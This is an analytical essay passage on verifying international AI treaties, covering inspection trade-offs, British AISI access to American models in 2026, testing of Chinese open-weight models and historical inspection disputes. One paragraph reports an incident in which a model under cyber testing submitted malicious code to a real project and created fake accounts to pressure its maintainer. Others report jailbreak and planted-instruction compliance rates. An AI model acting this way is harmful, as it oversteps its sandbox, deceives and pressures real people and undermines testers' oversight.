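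Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, so they expect limits on military AI to fail. Their data support this prediction only indirectly, because they left out technologies that merely enhance other weapons, which is much of what AI does for an army. The prediction also concerns agreements that ban military uses and allow civilian ones. A treaty that halted all training past a set capability would not require inspectors to work out what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles alone, but civilians would have lost their vehicles too. A halt on AI training would also harm the civilian economy to some extent, and it would not address integration.

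Close ties between a state and an AI firm raise integration. The armed forces may use a version of the commercial model, so an inspector who finds a way around the commercial version's safeguards may have found a weakness in the military one. Classified and commercial jobs may share a data centre. Even a purely commercial cluster matters to an enemy if the government could take it over in a war.

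Staff also link a firm's commercial work to its work for the state. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe inspections of developers that would include interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. An engineer who worked on a commercial model in spring and for the NSA in summer could probably answer an inspector's questions about the model, but would have to take care in every answer not to reveal anything about the NSA work.

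By this measure, American firms may be harder to inspect than Chinese ones. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 Cairo Review essay, finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in their country's military industry. Anthropic, by contrast, has placed engineers inside the NSA. But outsiders can see less of what happens in China, so the lack of evidence there is less reassuring than it would be in the United States.

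### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple rule can show how these ties might change a government's decision. It covers much less than Coe and Vaynman's model, and the numbers are made up. Suppose a state accepts an inspection if

B > q(wC + S)

B is the state's benefit from the agreement, and q is the chance that the inspection leaks the developer's secrets. C is the firm's loss from a leak, and w is the weight the state gives to that loss. S is the damage to the state's own security. The right-hand side is the state's expected loss from the inspection.

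Suppose a state would gain 10 from accepting inspection, and a firm would lose 50 if its secrets leaked. If the state has no close ties with the firm, it might count only a fifth of that loss and expect no damage to its security. With a one in ten chance of a leak, its expected loss is 0.1 × (0.2 × 50 + 0) = 1, which is less than the benefit, so it accepts inspection.

| Situation | q | w | S | Expected loss | Decision if B = 10 |
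|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close ties | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | Accept |
| State counts the firm's whole loss | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Accept |
| Armed forces rely on the model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 150 | 16 | Refuse |
| Both | 0.1 | 1 | 150 | 20 | Refuse |
| Both, with a smaller chance of a leak | 0.04 | 1 | 150 | 8 | Accept |

When the state counts the firm's whole loss and its armed forces also rely on the model, it refuses inspection unless q falls below 0.05. Technical protections might lower q that far. In this example, a government that cares about the firm only as an investor still accepts inspection, while one whose armed forces rely on the model refuses even if it cares little about the firm's profits. Different numbers could reverse this result, but it fits the earlier comparison of shareholdings and military contracts.

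B can change too. Baker and colleagues point out that extreme shared risks have led even rival powers to cooperate. If a serious AI accident raised B from 10 to 25, the state would accept inspection without new protections.

The formula covers only the host's side of the problem. Inspectors who see less are less likely to leak anything important, so q falls, but the agreement is also worth less if nobody can tell whether the parties are keeping it. A full account would make B depend on how much each side's inspectors can see.

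The formula also treats exposure as an accident, but under some proposals it would happen by design. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have its technical body pass everything it learns, including inspection results, unfiltered to the United States. A Chinese official who read that clause would set q at 1 for anything the inspectors recorded.

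C and S should include only what a leak would add to rivals' knowledge. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that if foreign spies already have everything an inspection might expose, the inspection does no further harm to security. Toner made a similar point about information that companies hold. A government may be reluctant to use this argument in public, because it would have to admit that the spies had succeeded.

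Refusing inspection can also harm a state, but the formula sets that harm at zero. Iraq's refusals contributed to an invasion, and an AI power might face sanctions or a faster arms race. The formula also assumes that a single decision-maker weighs the consequences, but in practice several agencies may have to agree.

### What changes when state and firm draw closer

Each agency that must consent could refuse, even if the expected loss is small. An American inspection that needs an export licence could depend on four departments. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all four would agree only 41 per cent of the time. Better technical protections might not persuade a department that objected for some other reason. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats verification as a technical question but acknowledges that legal,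 commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical limits do.

The government also counts a larger loss, because owning shares in the firm gives it a reason to raise w, and military use raises S. Vaynman and Volpe add that industrial espionage can become a security problem when it makes an adversary richer and therefore stronger. A government that thinks this way might set w above 1, which means it would worry more about the firm's trade secrets than the firm's own shareholders do.

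Suspicion of the inspectors also grows, with some reason. A foreign intelligence service has more to gain from recruiting an inspector when the developer also works for the armed forces, so q rises. Governments know that the CIA used the Iraq inspections to gather intelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists fear of Chinese espionage as one reason an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Washington would distrust fewer of that agency's inspectors, but the agency could not inspect DeepSeek.

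Meanwhile the rival needs to see more. When a purely commercial firm builds a large data centre, a foreign government can suppose the firm wants to sell more chatbots. When the firm's engineers also work with an intelligence agency, the same building might be used for cyber operations, and the foreign government will want to know what is running in it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum inspection the rival needs rises while the most the host can tolerate falls. A deal that was possible before may become impossible even if neither government has broken a promise.

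### How protective steps look from the other side

The Cairo Review essay argues that the greatest danger is that the United States and China each see the other's growing control over AI firms as preparation for conflict. According to the essay, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the American government will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often assume that China's private developers are effectively nationalised. The essay describes both views as possibly accurate but incomplete, because each government is struggling with a technology that is a product, a research tool and a possible weapon.

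Each side's restrictions can deepen the misunderstanding. If American officials restrict a model to keep it from foreign spies, Chinese officials may take this as evidence that the model is a weapon, stop engineers from travelling and discuss limits on foreign access to Chinese models. American officials may then suspect that China has something to hide and feel justified in tightening their own controls. The events of 2026 fit this sequence fairly well, and Chinese officials were reportedly worried about Mythos when they discussed their own restrictions. But China also had domestic reasons to keep its engineers and technology at home, so it might have acted similarly without the American order.

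Refusals also become harder to interpret as governments classify more and draw their developers closer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an international body thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would always refuse inspection. If honest states refuse only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises that estimate to 71 per cent. If honest states have so many secrets that they refuse 80 per cent of the time, a refusal raises it only to 24 per cent, and a cheating state can refuse with little harm to its reputation.

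### The case that state control makes inspection easier

One can also argue that state control should help an international body, because a government with power over a firm can order it to cooperate and compensate it for any damage. A private firm has good reason to refuse an inspection, since it bears most of the loss and receives only a small part of the benefit. In the illustration without close ties, the firm expects to lose 0.1 × 50 = 5. If its share of the agreement's benefit is 2, it will refuse, although the state would gain 10 and counts a loss of only 1.

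Independent firms can also prevent an agreement from being reached. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared they would expose its trade secrets. A government that directs its industry more firmly might have overruled such objections.

State control also helps inspectors rule out secret training runs. A developer can show them its own runs but cannot prove that nobody else in the country is conducting a secret one. Harack and colleagues explain that proving something does not exist is much harder than proving that it does. One remedy is to account for as much of the country's computing as possible, leaving less for a hidden project. A government can demand records from every data centre. The Cairo Review essay notes that China's current five-year plan already provides for national monitoring of computing,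 and such a system could produce much of what inspectors need.

The strongest evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which governments owned outright and guarded more closely than almost anything else. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and allowed inspections. Almost every other state disclosed where its nuclear energy facilities were. The best systems for verifying limits on arsenals, on the spread of weapons and on nuclear tests have had no known major failures, and they grew out of weaker systems. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, which mattered more to them.

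Central control helped the Soviet Union accept inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership came to believe the military was resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled it. In a country where the military or a powerful company could have blocked the agreement, the same conclusion might have made no difference.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. The preparation includes secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them. Harack and colleagues think an acceptable balance between openness and security is likely for most of the agreements they studied. They assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for sensitive work, so state involvement does not by itself defeat their argument.

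But the nuclear record is less encouraging than it first appears. Inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build a warhead or seeing commercial customers' data. AI inspectors need to run a model or study its records to judge what it can do, which brings them much closer to the secret itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors had to tell near-identical Soviet missiles apart, but that no comparable method can yet show conclusively what harm an AI system might cause. The good record is also based on only a few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier system for inspecting nuclear energy repeatedly missed secret facilities, and Iraq came close to a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared ones.

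A government that can order disclosure can also forbid it. Saddam had complete control over the palaces and the people in them, and he used it to keep inspectors out. State control therefore helps inspectors mainly after the leadership has decided it wants the agreement. Before that, it prevents a willing company from opening its files.

The kind of control a state has over a firm also matters. China can give orders to DeepSeek, and as far as is publicly known, its armed forces do not depend heavily on the company. If so, a Chinese leader who wanted an agreement might be able to open DeepSeek's files to inspectors more easily than an American president could open Anthropic's, because the president would also have to satisfy the agencies that use Claude.

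## What foreign testers have been allowed to see since 2025

American developers have let at least one foreign government test their most advanced models for several years. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the leading labs have usually given it new models before release, though no law requires it. In September 2026 the White House asked two of the labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, but it changed its mind in October. The episode is good evidence of how the United States treats an outside tester once it regards a model as a security matter, though few foreign testers would be more welcome there than a British one.

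### What AISI has been able to test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what they had shared with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, including versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed, and unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. Testers need versions with fewer safeguards because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. This is much more access than a customer gets, but it does not extend to the training logs that an international body would also want.

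AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, are about as close as any foreign government has come to establishing what a restricted American model can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which the model had to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the task, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

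Suppose a treaty had required a halt once a model could break into well-defended networks without human help, as in the first section's example. AISI could not have said whether Mythos had reached that point. The institute's simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

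Ten attempts are also too few to measure the model's success rate precisely. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so if the treaty had set a threshold of 50 per cent, the test would not have shown whether the model exceeded it. The result also depended on how much text the model was allowed to process. AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

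Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed that simulation in three of ten attempts and the first simulation in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An April finding that the model could not do the task would have been out of date by mid-May. A body that tests a model once can establish only what that version did at the time. To enforce a limit, it would need to test again, and the developer and its government would have to agree each time.

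### How Britain lost access and got it back

The European Union was the first to have trouble getting access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost the access to Mythos it had been promised in June, the month of the American export order. It began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

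AISI was luckier over the summer. It was testing Mythos 5 in July, when it discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute published an incident report and then a longer analysis, the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). It found no real-world harm, but called the incident serious and tightened its security. A government deciding whether to let foreigners test a model could reasonably ask how well their laboratory is sealed. (American developers had similar failures in their own tests.)

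Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report.

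Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. British officials did not criticise Anthropic in public and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

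On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to make American systems secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that the policy covered every new frontier model and applied "because they're American companies".

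Anthropic never gave a full public explanation, and it declined to comment to Politico. But when it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to admit more partners, including international ones, "as quickly as possible". That wording suggests that Anthropic did not consider the decision entirely its own.

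The request also seems to have covered three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test them before the Americans did.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision, and the British government confirmed the reversal the next day. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan (2026) quotes both remarks in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

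Access did resume, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. The institute reported on that work on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). By the next morning, the Chinese news site ifeng had summarised the results. It noted that AISI had also tested a newer model from an undisclosed developer, identified only by the code name DERWENT.

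| Model | Released or announced | What AISI received |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Tested in April, and a newer version by mid-May |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | In testing in July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Tested before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not before release |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not before release |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Tested before release |

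### Company choice, a security delay or protectionism

The White House request greatly weakens the explanation that Anthropic simply decided not to share Mythos 5.1, since it applied to both Anthropic and OpenAI. That explanation was reasonable when the news broke, because Anthropic had restricted the Mythos models on its own initiative since April and OpenAI was still sharing Astra. The Next Web pointed out that one withheld model might be a single decision rather than a policy. As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic could legally have refused the request, but it had received an export order three months earlier and was still in court with the Pentagon.

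The official explanation is that Washington wanted time to protect its own systems. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because whoever tests it first may learn of weaknesses in programs that American agencies use before anyone has repaired them. AISI works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency. The length of the delay also fits the official explanation. When Politico reported the request, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 23 days, less than the 30 days of early access that the June executive order allows the government.

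But the underlying model was already public, which weakens the security explanation. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards in fields such as cybersecurity, and Fable 5.1 was on general sale from 1 September. A British tester could therefore question the model like any other customer and try to get round its filters. AISI lacked the version without most of those filters, which some American organisations outside the government had. Washington might still have worried about that version, but it evidently did not think all software flaws had to be repaired before any outsider could use the model.

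British officials and some commentators feared protectionism. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that the real problem was Britain's regulation of online speech. The senior official's remark about American companies fits McBride's argument better than it fits a technical worry about unpatched software.

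The reversal is evidence against a settled protectionist policy, and so is AISI's access to Mythos 5.2. In early September, The Next Web had proposed as a test whether AISI would receive Anthropic's next frontier model before release. AISI apparently did not receive Opus 5.5 before release but did receive Mythos 5.2, so the result depends on which one counts as the next frontier model. A delay at the government's request best explains the record, but the motive is uncertain and may have included both security and commercial advantage. If the only aim had been to allow time for repairs, the hold should have ended for each model as American tests of it finished. Instead, it ended for everyone after a minister lobbied against it.

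How easily the White House interrupted access may matter more to Britain than its motive. It used no statute, export licence or classification decision. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it could not compel Washington to let an American company hand over a model that it does not sell there.

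The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would have helped in September, when a government was the obstacle. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that unexplained restrictions lead allies to build their own systems, as Europe did with the Galileo satellites for fear that the United States might cut off GPS.

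### Testing Chinese models without permission

Foreign testers have mostly examined Chinese models by downloading the published weights. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can withdraw a copy that someone already has.

CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models by running the downloaded weights on its own computers, and published the results in September 2025. The models did worse than American ones on most of the 19 sets of tests. In security tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on American models to obey harmful instructions planted in the material they were working on.

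The American government had an obvious interest in that outcome, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. If the models had been closed, outsiders would have had to decide whether to trust CAISI. But the weights were public, so anyone, including DeepSeek, could download the models and repeat the tests. This is an advantage for an international body whose members distrust one another, because if Chinese and American inspectors ran the same test on the same file and got different results, they could look for the reason together.

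The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more recent models and found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. To measure it, AISI needed access to both the Chinese and the American models. It could download the Chinese ones, but its access to the American ones depended largely on the developers' consent. A Chinese institute could test the same open models but would have no such access to Mythos, so it would have to rely on what AISI and others publish.

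American decisions could also reduce foreigners' access to Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same, their main supply of advanced AI and their fallback would both depend on Washington.

### What the weights leave out

DeepSeek has also published more about its training than most American developers do. Its account of the V3 model, released in December 2024, gives the size of the model, the amount of training text and the chip time. Outsiders can check whether these figures agree. A common estimate for the computing in a training run is

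operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

where the active parameters are the learned numbers that the model uses for each token. V3 has 37 billion of them, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, that is enough for 10²⁵ operations, so the chips would have worked at about a third of their peak. This is a believable figure.

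The check is weaker than it looks because, although anyone with the weights can count the parameters, the number of tokens and the chip-hours come only from DeepSeek. If the company had trained for twice as long on twice as much text and halved both figures in its report, the figures would still have agreed. DeepSeek said the total left out earlier research and experiments. An inspector who wanted to rule out undeclared training would care most about this omitted work, and would need computing logs to find it.

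Peer review revealed a little more. Eight outside experts reviewed DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model before Nature published it in September 2025, and the company supplied more detail about its data and safety tests in response to their questions. DeepSeek reported that turning the base model into R1 cost $294,000. Reviewers can question such a figure, but they do not normally visit the data centre to check it.

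A developer might also remove a dangerous ability from the version it releases and keep the fuller version for itself. To examine the fuller version, or any other unreleased model, an inspector in China would need the same kind of consent that AISI needs in the United States.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in voluntarily committing to assess severe risks and publish how they manage them. The commitments did not give any foreign government a right to test Zhipu's models before release.

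### What the two governments want from an international body

At the United Nations in September 2026, the heads of AI labs asked for shared standards, and the United States rejected global governance of AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. The United States voted against, although the panel only reviews evidence and cannot inspect anyone.

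President Trump has nonetheless supported one form of international verification. He told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". That plan would use AI to check on laboratories and does not include checks on AI developers. But it suggests that the administration objects more to an international body with authority over American companies than to the idea that states should prove they are keeping their promises. The administration might accept a narrow agreement with China about one capability more readily than a general regulator.

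The administration's position at home has also shifted. A Reuters report in The Straits Times treats the reversal over AISI as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. It also notes that Trump's AI task force had announced two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. Both steps are modest, and neither gives foreign governments any rights.

China sounds more welcoming, but its general support for an international AI body is poor evidence that it would admit inspectors. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, but also stressed respect for national sovereignty. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials described its work as cooperation, common standards and help for developing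 countries, none of which requires access to DeepSeek's files. China also did not join the September 2026 joint statement on frontier models.

Officials from the two governments also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting set up a way to check anything. The agreement on nuclear weapons would be extremely hard to verify because inspectors would have to examine each country's most secret command systems.

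### From an ally's institute to a body with rival members

The White House put the British institute's access on hold for several weeks, even though Britain shares intelligence with the United States more closely than almost any other country and the institute has no power to penalise an American company. The White House would probably hesitate much longer over inspectors who reported to a body that included China, especially if they asked for a Mythos model with its safeguards off.

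Access depends on the purpose of the testing as well as the tester's nationality. Many developers find AISI useful because it tells them about flaws they can fix. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that the same developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. AISI lacks the AI Office's legal powers and relies on goodwill, but it has seen a great deal. An international body that could declare a state in breach of a treaty would resemble the AI Office more than AISI, so developers and governments would have more reason to limit what it saw.

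It also could not always withhold names the way AISI did. AISI could publish its results on DERWENT without naming the developer because it aimed to describe a trend. A finding that an unnamed state has passed the limit would be of little use to the other parties.

The comparison is not entirely discouraging, because Britain had little to offer in return. It has no frontier developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic whose files the Americans wanted to see. China has DeepSeek and Alibaba, and an American president who would not open Mythos to British testers as a favour might open it to an international body in exchange for a look at what those two companies have not released.

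## Three inspection disputes over company records and plants

The United States and the Soviet Union made such a trade in 1987, when each agreed to let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile plants. Disputes over Chinese audit papers and Brazilian uranium centrifuges also ended with inspectors gaining access, although the Chinese and Brazilian governments received less in return.

### China's audit papers

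Auditors keep working papers that show how they checked a company's accounts. These papers include contracts, bank confirmations, interview notes and the auditors' reasons for accepting a figure. Since 2002, American law has required any firm that audits a company listed in the United States to register with a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and to show these papers to the board's inspectors. The inspectors judge the auditor's work and do not search the company itself. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

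For the companies, the papers contained ordinary trade secrets. Chinese authorities prevented full inspections for more than a decade, and DLA Piper (2022) mentions state secrets law as one of the authorities' grounds. They also objected to foreign regulators gathering evidence in China on their own, which China's Securities Law has expressly prohibited since 2020. The state secrets claim was plausible for some companies, such as PetroChina, the listed arm of the oil company whose well database Xue Feng was imprisoned for reselling. It was much less plausible for a coffee shop chain, but the PCAOB could not fully inspect either company's audits.

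Audit firms in China could not obey both the American and Chinese governments. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, demanded papers from Deloitte's Shanghai firm about Longtop Financial Technologies, a software company accused of fraud. Deloitte replied that its staff could go to prison in China if they complied. In 2014 an SEC judge ordered that the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks be banned from audit work before the agency for six months. The firms settled the next year for $500,000 each, before the ban took effect. The SEC eventually received papers through China's securities regulator, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, still had no regular inspections, because the Chinese government refused permission and the PCAOB could punish only the firms.

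Congress then put pressure on the Chinese government through Chinese companies that raised money in New York. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law on 18 December, according to National Law Review. It required the SEC to keep a list of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not fully inspect because of a foreign government's position. After three consecutive years on the list, a company's shares could no longer trade in the United States. More than 200 Chinese companies, together worth around $1 trillion, were at risk.

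On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three provisions that together would give it complete access. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its staff would see complete audit papers, with nothing blacked out, and could keep what they needed. They could question anyone who had worked on an audit.

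According to China's regulator, the Americans would receive the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. The two governments' descriptions are compatible, but an auditor may answer more carefully with a Chinese official in the room. As Davis Polk points out, the governments published only summaries of the protocol, so outsiders cannot check how it settles a disagreement over a secret.

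When the PCAOB announced the deal, its chair, Erica Williams, claimed complete access only "on paper". More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November, testing whether China would keep to the deal. They inspected eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PwC in Hong Kong. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier finding against China. The withdrawal restarted the three-year clock, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022).

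The inspectors' reports, published in May 2023, described serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, where the auditor had approved figures without enough evidence. This suggests that nobody had improved the files before the American inspectors saw them, although removing evidence from a file might also make it look deficient.

### Did the most sensitive papers leave first?

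On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, the oil company Sinopec, its petrochemical subsidiary in Shanghai, the aluminium producer Chalco and China Life Insurance. All five had left by mid-September, about when the inspectors started work in Hong Kong. Two state-owned airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, followed early in 2023. The companies cited the cost of keeping a listing that few investors used. Given the timing, it is at least as likely that Chinese officials wanted the companies with the most sensitive audits to leave the exchange before they admitted inspectors.

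If so, the plan worked only in part. Inspectors look at completed audits, and a company that leaves the exchange in September was still listed when its auditor signed the accounts in spring. The PCAOB reported that the eight audits it inspected included those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries, though it did not name them. China gained secrecy for future audits, because the PCAOB cannot demand papers from audits done after a company has left.

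The United States had itself forced some sensitive companies off its exchanges. In 2021 the New York Stock Exchange delisted China's three main telecommunications operators because a US government order banned investment in companies that the Pentagon linked to the Chinese military.

Other secrets may never have been in the audit papers. Chinese rules require a company to get official approval before it gives an auditor anything that contains state secrets. The PCAOB could check that an auditor's file was complete but had no way to see what the company had not shown the auditor. So the most sensitive records probably stayed out of its reach, some because companies delisted and others because auditors never had them. The PCAOB got full access to the rest, which still covered most of the market that American investors cared about.

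The bargain has held fairly well since then. The SEC's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) warned that the PCAOB would need the same access in 2023 and beyond. Later that month Congress strengthened the threat by shortening the period from three years to two. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and some of their staff, a total of $7.9 million.

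In 2025 American politics became a greater threat to the bargain than Chinese secrecy. In April, during a trade dispute, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would not rule out removing Chinese companies from American exchanges. If the United States did that to companies whose auditors had cooperated, China would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate left out that provision. Inspectors seem to have kept their access into 2026, though the evidence is mainly that no new PCAOB finding against China is known.

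### Centrifuge halls and the Hexapartite project

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed in a tall rotor. A plant connects hundreds or thousands of these machines with pipes, in groups called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, if the operator rearranges the pipes, material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, therefore wants to know what a cascade hall is producing.

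In 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to agree how to inspect centrifuge enrichment plants. Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany worked with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. The design of the machines was a trade secret, and the governments had also classified much of it.

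They had good reason to worry about leaks. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme. An inspector could in theory do the same, but Khan was an employee, so his case supports Toner's point that secrets are already exposed without inspectors.

Inspectors wanted to enter the cascade halls, because an operator could change the pipes there to make bomb material. Operators would have found it safer to keep inspectors outside and let them measure the uranium going in and out. The 1983 compromise was "limited-frequency unannounced access". At a commercial plant making low-enriched uranium, inspectors can ask to enter the hall without warning about 4 to 12 times a year, and the operator must let them in within two hours. They follow an agreed route, examine the pipework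 and can take measurements, but they may not look inside a machine. The two hours give the operator enough time to cover a sensitive part, but probably not enough to rebuild a cascade.

The six countries agreed to the same rules, so no company had to reveal more than its competitors. The arrangement has lasted four decades, and commercial centrifuge plants built later have largely followed it.

### Brazil's panels at Resende

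Brazil had not taken part in the project. Its enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, used centrifuges that the Brazilian navy had developed. Brazil called the design novel and feared that industrial competitors would copy it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). So by Brazil's account the secret was commercial, although it belonged to the navy.

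When inspectors arrived in April 2004, Brazil kept them to the area around the plant and let them monitor only the uranium arriving and leaving, the Arms Control Association reported that autumn. Walls and covers hid the equipment. Inspectors at European plants could at least see the centrifuges' outer casings, but Brazil did not allow this. A centrifuge's output rises with the length and speed of its rotor, so an expert who sees the casing can begin to estimate the output.

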